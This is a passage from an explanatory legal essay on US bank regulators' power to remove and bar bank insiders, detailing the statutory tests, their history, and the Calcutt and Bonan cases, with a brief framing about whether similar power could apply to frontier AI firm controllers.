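# Removal and Prohibition Orders against Bank Insiders, and Whether a Similar Power Could Reach the Controllers of Frontier AI Firms

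## The power to remove and bar bank insiders, and how it works

Bank regulators in the United States can remove a banker from office and bar that person from every insured bank in the country. The bar lasts for life unless the regulators lift it. Section 8(e) of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act (12 USC 1818(e)) gives them this authority, which covers tellers, chief executives and controlling shareholders. The regulator issues the order itself, without first going to court. *The Banker Removal Power* (Lin and Menand 2022), a history of the authority by two legal scholars, uses "removal power" for three sanctions. A removal order takes a person out of a post at a bank. A prohibition order bars a person from taking part in the affairs of any insured bank, whether or not the person still works at one. A suspension keeps a person out temporarily while the case is pending.

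The power fills a gap left by the vetting of buyers. Anyone who wants to acquire control of an insured bank must notify the regulator in advance under 12 USC 1817(j), and the regulator can block the purchase on several grounds, including the buyer's finances, competence, experience or integrity. This change-in-control approval happens only once, before the purchase. If the buyer passes, runs the bank decently for five years and then starts lending its money to his own companies, the approval process no longer helps, and it never covered the managers he hired along the way. Under section 8(e), the regulator can act at any later time, even for six years after the person has left. The same gap would exist at a frontier AI firm, meaning a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models, if a government vetted buyers of the firm but had no power over the people already running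 it.

### Which agency acts, and against whom

Three agencies hold the power, and which one acts depends mostly on the bank's charter. Under section 1813(q) of the U.S. Code (2011), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury, covers national banks and federal savings associations. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) covers state savings associations and state-chartered banks that have not joined the Federal Reserve System. The Federal Reserve covers state-chartered banks that have joined, as well as bank holding companies. U.S. branches of foreign banks are divided among the three agencies, and more than one agency can have authority over the same institution.

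The power covers "institution-affiliated parties", whom section 1813(u) sorts into four groups. The first is directors, officers, employees, agents and controlling stockholders. The second is anyone who has filed a change-in-control notice or should have, so a buyer who takes control without approval is still covered. The third is other shareholders, consultants, joint venture partners and anyone else whom the agency finds to be participating in the bank's affairs, which it can decide case by case. The fourth is outside professionals such as lawyers, appraisers and accountants. They are the hardest to reach, because the agency must show that they knowingly or recklessly took part in a violation, a breach of fiduciary duty or an unsafe practice, and that this caused or was likely to cause the bank more than a minimal loss or a significant adverse effect.

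A dominant shareholder is an institution-affiliated party even without a title or a seat on the board. The definition excludes a holding company, at least in its role as stockholder. But the removal power still covers the holding company's executives, because section 1818(b)(3) applies it to holding companies in the same manner as to banks.

### What the agency must prove

To issue an order against someone within its reach, the agency must establish a wrongful act, a resulting harm or gain, and a blameworthy state of mind. Lawyers call these the misconduct, effects and culpability tests. Each can be met in more than one way, and section 1818(e)(1) of the U.S. Code sets out the alternatives as follows.

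- Misconduct: the person, directly or indirectly, violated a law or regulation, a final cease-and-desist order, a condition that a regulator imposed in writing, or a written agreement between the bank and the regulator; or took part in an unsafe or unsound practice; or breached a fiduciary duty.
- Effects: by reason of that misconduct, the bank has suffered or will probably suffer financial loss or other damage; or the interests of its depositors have suffered or could suffer; or the person received a financial gain or other benefit.
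- Culpability: the misconduct involved personal dishonesty, or it demonstrated "willful or continuing disregard" for the safety or soundness of the institution.

To win, an agency must satisfy every test, but proving one of the alternatives within a test is enough to satisfy it.

The effects test looks the easiest to meet. It is satisfied if the banker gained financially, even if the bank lost nothing, or if depositors could have been harmed. The words "by reason of" raise the question of how closely the misconduct must have caused the harm, which the banker Harry Calcutt argued in his own case as a question of proximate cause. The misconduct test is also broad. An unsafe practice counts if it occurred in connection with any insured bank or "business institution", so a banker can lose his place at the bank for what he does at a different company.

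Congress never defined "unsafe or unsound practice" in the statute. The working definition comes from a memorandum that John Horne gave Congress in 1966, when he chaired the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which then supervised savings and loan associations. Horne defined the term as any action, or failure to act, that departs from generally accepted standards of prudent operation and that could, if continued, create an abnormal risk of loss or damage to the institution, its shareholders or the insurance fund. A practice can therefore be unsafe before it causes any loss. The definition also depends heavily on what prudent bankers generally accept, so it presupposes an industry old enough to have such standards.

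The case of Maverick National Bank shows how the tests fit together. A Senate committee that investigated the bank failures of 1891 found, as Lin and Menand recount, that the bank's president had lent himself $1.3 million when its capital was only $400,000, and had routed smaller loans through clerks, pages and minors. Today, his conduct would very probably satisfy every test. The loans exceeded the legal limits, which is misconduct. He had the use of the money, which is a benefit, and the straw borrowers are good evidence of dishonesty. If he had instead lent far too much to outside customers, and done so openly, the agency could not rely on dishonesty and would have to show willful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety. The obvious evidence would be a file of warnings that he had read and ignored. If he had been bad at judging credit but had tried to fix the problems when examiners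 complained, the agency probably could not prove culpability, however much the bank lost.

Section 1818(e)(2) allows the agency to seek removal from office for a short list of offences without meeting the effects and culpability tests. These include violations of the currency-reporting and anti-money-laundering law that were not inadvertent, and violations by officers or directors of the rules against serving at competing banks. The agency can also seek to remove an officer or director who knew of somebody else's money-laundering violation, but it must consider whether that person took appropriate action to stop it. This is the closest the statute comes to making failed oversight a ground for removal, and it applies only to money-laundering violations.

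### From the notice to the court of appeals

A case begins when the agency serves a notice on the banker. The notice must state the facts that make up the grounds for the order and set a time and place for a hearing. The hearing must be held between 30 and 60 days after service, though the Attorney General, or the banker for good cause, can ask for a different date. A banker who does not appear at the hearing is treated as having consented to the order.

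The hearing takes place in the federal judicial district where the bank has its home office. It has been open to the public by default since 1990, when Congress removed a sentence that had made such hearings private. An administrative law judge, who is an agency official, hears the evidence and recommends a decision, but the recommendation is not binding. The Comptroller makes the final decision at the OCC, and the governing boards make it at the other two agencies. The decision must include findings of fact and be issued within 90 days after the agency tells the parties that the case is before it.

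For many years, the OCC brought the cases against national bankers and the Federal Reserve Board decided whether to issue an order. Congress ended this arrangement in 2006, according to the amendment notes to section 1818 of the U.S. Code, *Termination of status as insured depository institution*. Each agency now both brings and decides its own cases, and the banker Frank Bonan has challenged whether it may do so without a jury.

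A contested order takes effect 30 days after service. Within those 30 days, the banker can petition the federal court of appeals for the bank's home circuit or the one in Washington, D.C. The court can affirm, modify or set aside the order. The order stays in force during the review unless the court specifically suspends it, and section 1818(i)(1) closes off most other routes into court. The full process can take years. The Federal Reserve served a notice and a suspension on Ernest Vickers III in September 1990, and the order that Lin and Menand found in his case dates from 1995.

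Someone under an order may not participate "in any manner" in the affairs of an insured bank, or hold office at a credit union, a farm credit institution, a federal home loan bank or a bank regulatory agency. Section 1818(e)(6) also forbids voting for a director and soliciting or voting proxies. These limits matter most to owners such as Ghaith Pharaon and Roque De La Fuente. The person can return only with written consent from both the agency that issued the order and the regulator of the institution they want to join, and the consent becomes public. Knowingly violating the order is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and up to five years in prison.

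An agency can still proceed against an insider who has resigned, or whose bank has closed, if it serves its notice or order within six years after the person left the bank.

A banker can also settle without a hearing by accepting a consent order. The banker usually admits nothing, the order takes effect on the date it specifies, and the banker gives up the right to appeal, because section 1818(h)(2) excludes such orders from review. The public may learn little from the order. A December 1994 consent order against Charles Rowland described him only as a former institution-affiliated party and gave no reason for the sanction. Agencies can also seek a civil money penalty, a fine with lower thresholds. For the bottom tier, which the statute sets at up to $5,000 a day, any violation of a law or regulation is enough, without proof of dishonesty, disregard or harm.

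### Suspensions, criminal charges and convictions

A hearing can take months, and a banker who stays in place could keep taking the bank's money in the meantime. Section 1818(e)(3) therefore lets the agency suspend a person without a judge's prior approval as soon as it has served its notice of intention to remove or bar, if it determines that the suspension is necessary to protect the bank or its depositors. The suspension takes effect on service and lasts until the agency drops the charges or its final order takes effect, so in a case that goes on for years it may matter more than the final order. The banker has ten days to ask a federal district court for a stay.

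Under section 1818(g), the agency may also suspend an institution-affiliated party who has been charged with a crime of dishonesty or breach of trust punishable by more than a year in prison, or with certain money-laundering and currency-reporting offences. The agency need only find that the person's continued service may threaten depositors or may threaten to impair public confidence in the bank; it does not have to prove the misconduct. In 1981, the Federal Reserve suspended a man who was both chairman and president of his bank after a grand jury indicted him for tax and currency-reporting violations. The suspended person can ask within 30 days to appear before the agency and argue that their continued service poses no threat. After a final conviction, the agency may remove or bar the person, and must do so for the money-laundering and currency offences. After an acquittal, the agency can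 still bring an ordinary case under section 8(e).

By statute, if suspensions leave a national bank with too few directors for a quorum, the remaining directors exercise all the board's powers. If none remain, the Comptroller appoints temporary directors.

12 USC 1829 also bars some people automatically, without an order. Anyone convicted of a crime of dishonesty, breach of trust or money laundering may not work at an insured bank, own or control one, or otherwise take part in its affairs, unless the FDIC consents in writing. The same applies to anyone who entered a pretrial diversion programme on such a charge. The bank also has a duty not to let the person in. In 2022 Congress exempted many old and minor offences. When there is a conviction, a criminal court has already established the offence, and the individual must ask for an exception.

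### How Congress widened, narrowed and widened the power

By 1891 the Comptroller of the Currency had known for years that Maverick National Bank exceeded its lending limits, but he could do nothing to its president except write letters telling the bank to stop. His only other option was to sue to forfeit the bank's charter, which would have closed the bank and hurt the depositors whom the limits protected. A. Barton Hepburn, Comptroller in 1892, asked Congress for the power to remove officers and directors after a hearing. He expected to use it rarely because its existence would deter misconduct. The bill failed, as did his successors' requests, including several during Woodrow Wilson's presidency.

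Congress gave the Federal Reserve Board power to remove bank directors and officers only after thousands of banks had collapsed. Senator Carter Glass told colleagues that the Comptroller's files on the large banks that had failed contained five years of protests against their practices. Section 30 of the Banking Act of 1933 allowed removal, after notice and a hearing, for what the summary in the U.S. Code (2021) calls "continued" violations of law or "continued" unsafe or unsound practices. A warning had to come first. The Board's orders were secret and the act did not provide for appeal, but the Supreme Court held in 1947 that courts could review the orders.

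The Board used section 30 only a handful of times in three decades, and a case it declined to bring shows the limits of the power. In 1950 the Comptroller was ready to seek the removal of the directors of the Continental National Bank and Trust Company in Salt Lake City, which had one of the thinnest capital cushions of any national bank. Walter Cosgriff, who led the bank, replied that capital was a matter for directors and stockholders. The Board declined to proceed partly because it feared that a court would want to see abnormal losses, and the bank had none yet. Lin and Menand found in the archives that the Board also saw a deeper problem. Even if it won, the stockholders could elect other directors to carry on the same policies, because section 30 did not take away their votes. Threatening removal sometimes achieved more. When the Board scheduled hearings in 1952 against nearly all the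 officers and directors of a bank in Fort Smith, Arkansas, the president stepped down and sold his stock.

The Financial Institutions Supervisory Act of 1966 let the agencies issue suspensions and cease-and-desist orders and prohibit a person from taking any further part in the bank's affairs. It extended the removal power to the FDIC, added breach of fiduciary duty as a ground and dropped the need for a prior warning. But it also confined removal to cases of personal dishonesty with substantial loss to the bank or serious prejudice to depositors. The Senate Banking Committee explained that "unsafe" and "unsound" had no fixed meaning, and it feared orders that rested on "nothing more than a difference of opinion" about debatable questions of management. That fear was reasonable, but the limit left regulators unable to remove a banker like Cosgriff, who took his risks openly and defended them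 in the newspapers.

Bank failures in the 1970s shifted opinion toward a broader removal power. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 1977 that most recent failures came from self-serving lending or incompetence, and it recommended that agencies be able to remove officers for gross negligence. Congress passed a somewhat narrower change in 1978. It kept dishonesty as a ground for removal, added willful or continuing disregard as an alternative, and allowed regulators to show a banker's own financial gain instead of harm to the bank. Regulators were slow to recognize the change. At hearings on the failure of Penn Square Bank in 1982, an OCC official insisted that the agency still had to find a personal act of dishonesty before starting a removal, and the committee's chairman replied that the OCC was ignoring the statute.

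Congress widened the power again in 1989, after the savings and loan crisis, and gave it roughly its present form. The new law extended the power from officers, directors and other participants to all institution-affiliated parties, and added violations of written conditions and agreements as grounds. It deleted "substantial" and "seriously" from the effects test and made the bar industry-wide. It also created the six-year rule, which overturned a court decision from the same year that had let bankers escape by leaving before the agency acted.

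### No separate test of fitness

None of this lets a regulator remove a banker simply for being the wrong person to run a bank. The word "unfitness" appeared in section 1818(e) until 1989, in a separate paragraph preserved in the U.S. Code's amendment notes. That paragraph covered directors and officers whose damaging conduct had occurred at another bank or business, as well as other people who took part in a bank's affairs. It required the agency to show substantial loss or other damage, then dishonesty or willful or continuing disregard, "and, in addition", unfitness to continue. Unfitness was therefore never a ground for removal by itself. Congress made regulators' work easier by deleting the requirement, but did not give them a general power to judge character.

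A federal rule on the boards of savings associations rests on the same distinction. According to its preamble, in vLex's *Federal savings association bylaws; integrity of directors*, Congress had authorised agencies to bar wrongdoers but had not decided whether everyone else was qualified to serve as a director.

Removal differs most from change-in-control approval in what the agency must prove. A regulator who doubts a buyer's integrity or competence can refuse the purchase for that reason, without waiting for the buyer to harm a bank. If the same doubts arise a year after the purchase, they justify only further investigation. To remove the owner, the agency must prove an act, an effect and a guilty state of mind, unless a criminal charge or one of the listed offences provides other grounds.

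## Harry Calcutt: what a regulator must prove against a bank's chief executive

Harry Calcutt's case shows how much work it can take to prove an act, an effect and a guilty state of mind. Calcutt was president, chief executive and chairman of Northwestern Bank in Traverse City, Michigan, from 2000 until he retired in 2013. He was also the largest shareholder of the bank's parent company, with about ten percent of its stock. The FDIC charged him in August 2013 and issued prohibition orders against him in 2020 and 2026. He is challenging the second order in court.

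### The loans to the Nielson companies

By 2009 the bank's largest borrower was a group of nineteen companies controlled by the Nielson family. They held real estate and oil and gas interests and owed the bank about $38 million. In 2010 examiners put the debt at roughly 47 percent of the bank's Tier 1 capital, the core funds that absorb a bank's losses, according to the FDIC's *Decision and Order to Remove and Prohibit from Further Participation* (2020). The bank had little protection if the companies defaulted, because nobody in the family had personally guaranteed the loans, although the bank's policy called for it, and the bank could not use one company's collateral to cover another's debt.

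Examiners had flagged the size of the exposure since 2008, and Calcutt seems to have worried early about how it looked. In April 2008 he and a loan officer, William Green, asked the Nielsons to stop recording transfers between their companies as loans. They suggested that a company with spare cash pay it to its owners, who could then pass it to the company that needed it. Judge Boggs, who wrote the majority opinion for the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit in *Calcutt v. FDIC* (2022), explained that this would conceal from regulators how far the companies shared their funds.

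The recession then hit the Nielsons' property business. On 21 August 2009 Cori Nielson, one of the group's managers, emailed Calcutt that the companies would pay nothing more until the bank agreed to discuss an overall restructuring. They stopped paying on 1 September. Calcutt later testified that he thought they were "posturing". He had some reason to think so, since their holdings were worth about $112 million, including $7 million to $9 million in cash or its equivalent. But he did not check, and he turned down Nielson's offer of updated financial information. She testified that he repeatedly expressed worry that a new agreement might raise "red flags" with regulators.

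By the end of November most of the loans were 90 days overdue and on nonaccrual status, meaning the bank had stopped counting the interest as income. On 30 November the two sides agreed on what became known as the Bedrock Transaction, after one of the companies, Bedrock Holdings. The bank lent Bedrock $760,000, which the group would use to make payments on all its loans until April 2010. The bank also gave up its claim on $600,000 of collateral from another Nielson company, and that money cleared the arrears. It renewed the loans that had matured, including one of $4.5 million. The bank was largely paying itself with its own money, but the next day the Nielson loans came off the nonaccrual list and its books again showed its biggest borrower as up to date.

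### What Calcutt hid

The bank's policy required two-thirds of the directors to approve a loan to such a large borrower. The directors did not receive the proposal until March 2010, months after the bank had paid out the money. The write-up they received, which Calcutt had initialed, requested a new $760,000 loan for "working capital requirements". It left out that the bank had already made the loan, that the Nielsons had stopped paying in September, and that the new money was for payments on the old loans.

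Calcutt also misled the regulators. In May 2010, before a June FDIC examination, he signed a questionnaire stating that he knew of no loans the bank had renewed without fully collecting the interest, and none made for the benefit of someone other than the named borrower. That month he took part in a decision to sell several Nielson loans to two affiliated banks, taking them off Northwestern's books just before the examiners arrived. Green told the Nielsons' finance chief that he and Calcutt would remain the contacts for those loans. Northwestern bought the loans back in late September, when they were delinquent and past maturity, and by then the Nielsons had stopped paying again. In December the bank released another $690,000 of collateral to cover a few months of payments, and after January 2011 the companies were in default for good.

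The FDIC appears to have learned much of this from the borrower. Shortly before the next examination, in August 2011, Cori Nielson sent the agency a binder with about 267 pages of correspondence, some of which examiners had not found in the bank's loan file. When they questioned Calcutt that September, he told them that the Bedrock loan was working capital connected with the purchase of another business. Asked about the collateral, he replied, "I thought we still had them". He also attributed payments to the Nielsons' "vast resources between oil, gas, and rentals", although the bank had funded those payments by releasing collateral.

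The FDIC then ordered the bank to charge off $6.443 million of the Nielson loans, which means writing it off as unlikely to be collected. In July 2012 the bank charged off a further $30,000 on the $760,000 Bedrock loan.

### Misconduct: a bad deal or an unsafe practice?

The FDIC brought charges against Calcutt, Green and Richard Jackson, an executive vice president and director. Green and Jackson accepted prohibition orders in 2015, and Jackson also agreed to pay $75,000, but Calcutt went to a hearing.

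The FDIC relied on unsafe or unsound practices and breaches of fiduciary duty, and did not argue that Calcutt had broken a specific law or regulation. Its evidence was that he had approved the Bedrock Transaction without the financial analysis or personal guarantees that the bank's policy required, had kept information from the directors, and had repeatedly misled examiners.

Calcutt replied that other people were responsible for any wrongdoing, that they had acted without his knowledge or approval, and that the directors had verbally approved the deal in November and December 2009. The administrative law judge did not believe him about the directors. The transaction does not appear in the board's minutes from September 2009 to March 2010, and two directors testified that nobody had discussed it with them before March. Boggs held that an officer breaches his duty of care if he knows what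 his staff are doing and lets it continue. Green reported directly to Calcutt, often sought his approval during the negotiations, and had sent him a memo about the Bedrock loan in November 2009.

Calcutt had a better argument about the size of the risk. If an unsafe practice must create an abnormal risk of loss, he said, this one did not qualify, because the new loan and the collateral released with it came to less than $1.4 million and the bank had more than $70 million in Tier 1 capital. The FDIC answered that it did not have to show any threat to the bank's stability. Boggs doubted this but did not need to settle the point, because the deal concerned a borrower whose debts equalled half the bank's capital. Hiding information from regulators can also be an unsafe practice itself, and Calcutt had not addressed that finding on appeal.

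Concealing the loan probably damaged his case more than making it. If he had made it openly, with the directors' approval, he could have defended it as an attempt to help a large customer through a recession.

Judge Murphy, who dissented in *Calcutt v. FDIC*, thought the FDIC had misread the misconduct test. He argued that a "practice" is a habit, whereas most of the agency's findings concerned a single transaction. The statute's next clause covers any "act, omission, or practice" that breaches a fiduciary duty, so Congress evidently knew how to cover a single act. Murphy also objected to the usual definition of an unsafe practice, which courts had taken from Horne's 1966 memorandum in the legislative record instead of from the words of the statute. He thought courts should read a law strictly when it can deprive people of their livelihoods.

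Murphy's reading of "practice" is plausible, but Calcutt might have lost even under it. His false answers in 2010 and 2011 and the sale of the loans before an examination look like a pattern. Even on Murphy's reading, one act is enough for a breach of fiduciary duty, although Murphy complained that he could not tell what standard of care the FDIC had applied.

### Effects: how much of the loss did he cause?

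The effects test caused the FDIC the most trouble. In 2020 its board counted four effects: the $30,000 charge-off, the $6.443 million in other loan losses, the fees the bank paid to lawyers and accountants because of the Nielson loans, and the dividends Calcutt received as a shareholder. The board also said that a banker "need not be the proximate cause of the harm" to be liable.

Lawyers divide causation into two questions. The first is whether the harm would have happened anyway. Murphy used the example of a badly built dam that breaks and floods a neighbor's land. If a once-in-a-century storm would have caused the flood even with a perfect dam, the builder's negligence did not cause it. The second question, called proximate cause, is whether the act and the harm are connected closely enough to justify holding the person responsible. Without such a limit, people would be liable for remote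 consequences that nobody could have predicted. According to the majority, proximate cause depends on how substantial, direct and foreseeable the connection is.

The FDIC argued that the harm need only be reasonably foreseeable or have some causal "nexus" with the misconduct. All three judges disagreed, because the Supreme Court had read the test's phrase "by reason of" to require proximate cause in other statutes.

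The Nielsons were in trouble before the Bedrock Transaction, and by September 2009 many of their loans exceeded the value of the property behind them. Even if the bank had refused the deal and started collecting immediately, it might still have lost a great deal. A regulator that blames the chief executive for the whole loss is therefore blaming him partly for the recession's effect on the property market.

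The majority went through the four effects and accepted some of them.

- **The $30,000 charge-off.** The majority accepted it, because Calcutt had been closely involved in negotiating and approving the transaction.
- **The $6.443 million.** It accepted an unstated part. The bank would probably have lost something whatever Calcutt did, but he made matters worse by lending more, and his concealment kept the directors and regulators from limiting the damage.
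- **The professional fees.** It rejected these, since banks hire lawyers and accountants all the time.
- **The dividends.** It accepted at least some of them. The bank's inflated earnings had supported its dividend to the holding company, which then paid its own shareholders. The judges relied partly on common sense here, because the FDIC had no specific evidence of how the holding company set its dividend.

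Since one valid effect was enough, the majority upheld the order in June 2022 by two votes to one.

Murphy would have sent the case back because the FDIC had never asked what would have happened without the misconduct. He wrote that if the recession would have cost the bank $7 million had it begun collecting at once, the Bedrock Transaction would have saved it money. He raised the same problem with the concealment, since Calcutt's failure to ask the directors caused no loss if they would have approved the loan anyway. Calcutt also said the holding company could have paid its shareholders the same dividends without the $462,950 it received from the bank in mid-2011, but the FDIC had not asked whether it would have done so.

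The size of the harm also mattered to the sanction, because the statute allows the FDIC to bar a banker who meets the tests but does not require it to. By Murphy's count, the agency had blamed Calcutt for more than $8 million when it chose a ban, and Murphy thought it might choose differently if the true figure was a small fraction of that. This seems right, because although the majority's answer to the legal question was reasonable, the majority could not know what penalty the FDIC would have chosen for a much smaller loss.

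### Culpability

The FDIC found that Calcutt had shown personal dishonesty and a willful and continuing disregard for the bank's safety. He admitted that his answers on the 2010 questionnaire were wrong but called the errors "inadvertent and unintentional". That is hard to believe, because he helped arrange the sale of some of the same borrower's loans in the month he signed the questionnaire. His answers to examiners in September 2011 were also false, and they concerned transactions he had approved himself.

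Calcutt did not dispute his culpability in the Sixth Circuit but argued that a ban was excessive, given his age and his later clean record at another bank. The majority agreed that a ban was an extraordinary sanction but found that the FDIC had the discretion to choose it.

### The Supreme Court and the second order

The full Sixth Circuit declined to rehear the case on 15 September 2022, according to the *Appendix* to Calcutt's Supreme Court petition. Calcutt called his punishment "the death penalty of administrative sanctions", Courthouse News reported. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, his lawyers Blatt, Harris and colleagues (2023) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the appeals court should have returned the case to the FDIC once it found that the agency had applied the wrong legal standards.

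They relied on *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), which held that a court can uphold an agency's order only on the grounds the agency itself gave. Boggs had thought it pointless to send the case back to the agency because the evidence amply supported the result. By April 2023 even the FDIC was asking the Supreme Court to return the case to its board, according to Law360's *Harry C. Calcutt, III, Petitioner v. Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation* (2023).

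In an unsigned opinion on 22 May 2023, the Supreme Court told the Sixth Circuit to return the case to the FDIC without further proceedings of its own, according to *Calcutt v. FDIC* (2023) by the Washington Legal Foundation, which had supported Calcutt. The justices did not decide whether his conduct justified a ban.

The FDIC began its new review in 2024 and issued its second order on 16 April 2026, according to Banking Dive. The order imposed the same ban and $125,000 penalty. According to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *FDIC reaffirms prohibition order and penalty for former bank executive* (2026), the agency this time found that Calcutt's misconduct was a "direct, substantial, and foreseeable" cause of losses, and rejected his argument that the wider economy had broken the causal chain. It held him responsible for the $30,000 charge-off, for an unwarranted dividend, and for "all or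 some portion" of the $6.443 million.

That last finding is still vague. If the FDIC cannot put a figure on Calcutt's share, it has not fully answered Murphy's question about how much the bank would have lost anyway. But a court could uphold the order based on the $30,000 or the dividend alone.

Calcutt has petitioned the Sixth Circuit again, in case No. 26-3393. McGinley, Kulp and colleagues (2026) support him in *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Chamber of Commerce of the United States*, arguing that he had a right to a jury, an argument Frank Bonan has also made. The case was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Calcutt v. Federal Deposit Insurance Corp* (2026).

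### Nearly thirteen years from the charges to the second order

- **20 August 2013:** The FDIC charged Calcutt, sixteen months after it opened its investigation.
- **September 2015:** An administrative law judge held an eight-day hearing.
- **6 June 2017:** The judge issued his recommended decision.
- **July 2018:** The FDIC reassigned the case, after the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission had not properly appointed similar judges.
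- **October and November 2019:** A second judge held a new hearing, which lasted seven days.
- **3 April 2020:** The second judge recommended a ban and a $125,000 penalty.
- **15 December 2020:** The FDIC's board adopted both.
- **5 January 2021:** The Sixth Circuit suspended the order while it considered the case.
- **10 June 2022:** The Sixth Circuit upheld the order.
- **22 May 2023:** The Supreme Court sent the case back.
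- **16 April 2026:** The FDIC imposed the ban and the penalty again.
- **2 July 2026:** The Chamber of Commerce filed its brief in Calcutt's new challenge.

Some of this delay came from two unusual problems. The problem with the first judge's appointment added almost three years between the two recommended decisions, and the dispute over the FDIC's first order, including its mistake about causation, added more than five. But the case was slow even before either problem arose. Calcutt's first hearing began two years after the charges, although the statute's default is 30 to 60 days, and the first recommendation came almost two years after that.

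Green and Jackson were out of banking by 2015 because they settled. Calcutt left Northwestern in 2013, and a competitor bought the bank the following year. When the Sixth Circuit ruled on his ban in June 2022, he was chairman of State Savings Bank, also in Michigan.

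## Frank Bonan: whether an agency may decide these cases without a jury

The FDIC both charged Harry Calcutt and decided his case. Frank Bonan, an Illinois banker whom the FDIC barred in 2024, argued that the Constitution entitled him to a jury instead. The federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, ruled against him on 12 August 2026 but called the question close.

### The loan to 618 Holdings

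Bonan was chairman of Grand Rivers Community Bank and sat on its loan committee. In *Frank William Bonan, II v. Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation*, Judge Scudder (2026) wrote that Bonan ran the bank "with an iron fist". Bonan was also a director and regional president of another bank, People's National. Both banks had lent to Evergreen, an oil-drilling business, and Bonan managed each bank's relationship with it.

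Oil drilling slumped in 2015, and Bonan worried that Evergreen could not service its debts. He proposed that Evergreen sell the warehouse that served as its headquarters, use the proceeds to pay down its loans, and rent the building back. People's National had a first mortgage of $358,000 on the warehouse, and Grand Rivers had a second mortgage of $638,000. Bonan originally planned to buy the warehouse through his own company, but in December he asked James Harbison and Adam Tate to buy it with a loan from Grand Rivers. Both men worked for him personally and lived rent-free in housing he owned. Harbison earned $62,000 a year and owed $190,000 more than he owned. Tate earned $27,000 a year and had a net worth of $20,000.

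On 23 December the board approved a $1.25 million loan to the buyers' company, 618 Holdings, which would not legally exist for another week. Three directors voted in favor and two abstained, including Bonan, who had at first voted yes. The bank's chief financial officer later testified that he voted yes on Bonan's instructions because he was afraid of losing his job.

The final loan was for $1.26 million, with payments of $93,035 a year. Harbison and Tate together earned $89,000. They could repay only if Evergreen paid its rent, and $150,000 of the Grand Rivers loan went into an account to cover the first eighteen months of that rent. Most of the remaining money paid off the two mortgages. Bonan's other bank got its $358,000 back, while Grand Rivers replaced a $638,000 mortgage with a loan about twice that size to two men who could not afford it.

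FDIC examiners criticized the loan within weeks. 618 Holdings eventually defaulted, and Grand Rivers wrote off about $514,000 and ended up with the warehouse. The FDIC also blamed Bonan for pressuring his staff into a mistake that lost the bank its first claim on one of Evergreen's drilling rigs. It charged him in May 2021, and an administrative law judge held a six-day hearing in January 2023. The FDIC's board imposed a prohibition order and a $105,000 civil money penalty in December 2024. The Seventh Circuit halted the order a month later, according to Law360's *Frank William Bonan, II v. FDIC*.

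The three appeals judges readily found enough evidence that Bonan had breached his duty of care to the bank and should have foreseen the loss. For culpability, the FDIC relied on willful disregard instead of dishonesty. Bonan knew what his employees earned and pushed the loan through anyway.

### Why the Seventh Circuit did not require a jury

The Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in "Suits at common law". In eighteenth-century England, the common-law courts used juries, but the separate courts of equity, which handled matters such as trusts, did not.

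Bonan relied on *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had fined George Jarkesy for securities fraud in in-house proceedings, and the Supreme Court held that he had a right to a jury. Courts applying *Jarkesy* first ask whether a claim is legal in nature, which depends mostly on the remedy. If the claim is legal, they ask whether it falls under an exception for "public rights" cases, which Congress may let an agency decide without a jury.

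The first question was easy in Bonan's case because a fine meant to punish is a typical common-law remedy, as the FDIC conceded. Bonan asked the judges to treat the ban as a legal remedy too, and the FDIC did not object. The Seventh Circuit therefore did not have to decide whether a ban without a fine would raise the jury question.

The case turned on the public-rights exception, which the Supreme Court has never clearly defined. Scudder worked from three of its decisions.

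- ***Atlas Roofing* (1977).** A federal commission fined two employers for breaking workplace safety rules. The Supreme Court allowed this without a jury because Congress had created new duties, unknown to the common law, that the government enforced on the public's behalf.
- ***Granfinanciera* (1989).** Congress had put an old common-law claim, for recovering property transferred to cheat creditors, into the Bankruptcy Code. The Supreme Court held that relabeling the claim did not take away the right to a jury.
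- ***Jarkesy* (2024).** Securities fraud was also an old claim in a new statute. It targeted the same conduct as common-law fraud and used the same terms, so the Court treated it as "a common law suit in all but name".

*Jarkesy* narrowed *Atlas Roofing* without overruling it. Scudder concluded that an agency may decide a claim that Congress invented, but not one that resembles a suit the common-law courts heard in 1789. He then compared the two kinds of misconduct in Bonan's case with the law in 1789.

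He found no such common-law precursor for an unsafe or unsound practice. The phrase probably came from nineteenth-century state banking laws, and Congress first used it in 1933. The usual definition, from Horne's 1966 memorandum, concerns risks to a bank's solvency, and the judges found no common-law suit from the founding period that targeted the same conduct.

Breach of fiduciary duty was a harder question because the claim is much older. But in 1789 it belonged to the courts of equity, and Bonan did not show that anyone then applied it to bank directors. The first reported cases on directors' liability date from the nineteenth century. From the 1890s, American courts increasingly treated a bank director's carelessness as a common-law wrong, and Congress made breach of fiduciary duty a ground for sanctions only in 1966. If Scudder had compared the statute with the common law of 1966, Bonan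 would have had a much better case. In *Jarkesy*, the Supreme Court did not say which date to use when a common-law claim developed after the founding. ABA Banking Journal's *Seventh Circuit upholds FDIC’s in-house enforcement process* (2026) described the choice of date as a new gloss on the Court's test.

### Why the court called the question close

Scudder discussed the weakness in this reasoning in a separate part of his opinion. The public-rights doctrine is an exception to Article III of the Constitution, which gives the federal courts power over cases "in Law and Equity". If Article III protects both, it is odd that an agency can take over an old equity claim but not an old common-law claim. The Supreme Court's first decision on public rights, in 1856, said that Congress could not withdraw from the courts a suit at common law, in equity or in admiralty. In 1989 the Court said, without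 having to decide the point, that claims for breach of fiduciary duty involve private rights.

Scudder followed *Jarkesy* because that decision limited *Atlas Roofing* only for claims that resemble common-law suits, and because he thought a lower court should not guess what the Supreme Court will do next. He expected the justices to take up the question of equity claims eventually.

The order against Bonan is vulnerable if the Supreme Court takes fiduciary breach claims away from the agencies, which it is more likely to do than with unsafe practice claims. The judges upheld the order only for fiduciary breach, the ground that made the jury question close. They did not decide whether the loan was also an unsafe practice, a question that would have raised the dispute over bank stability from Calcutt's case.

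### Ortega: the same answer from the history of banking

Eleven months earlier, the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, had also refused to require a jury, but for a different reason. In *Ortega v. Office of the Comptroller of the Currency*, Judge Wiener (2025) focused more on who had historically policed banks than on the origins of each claim.

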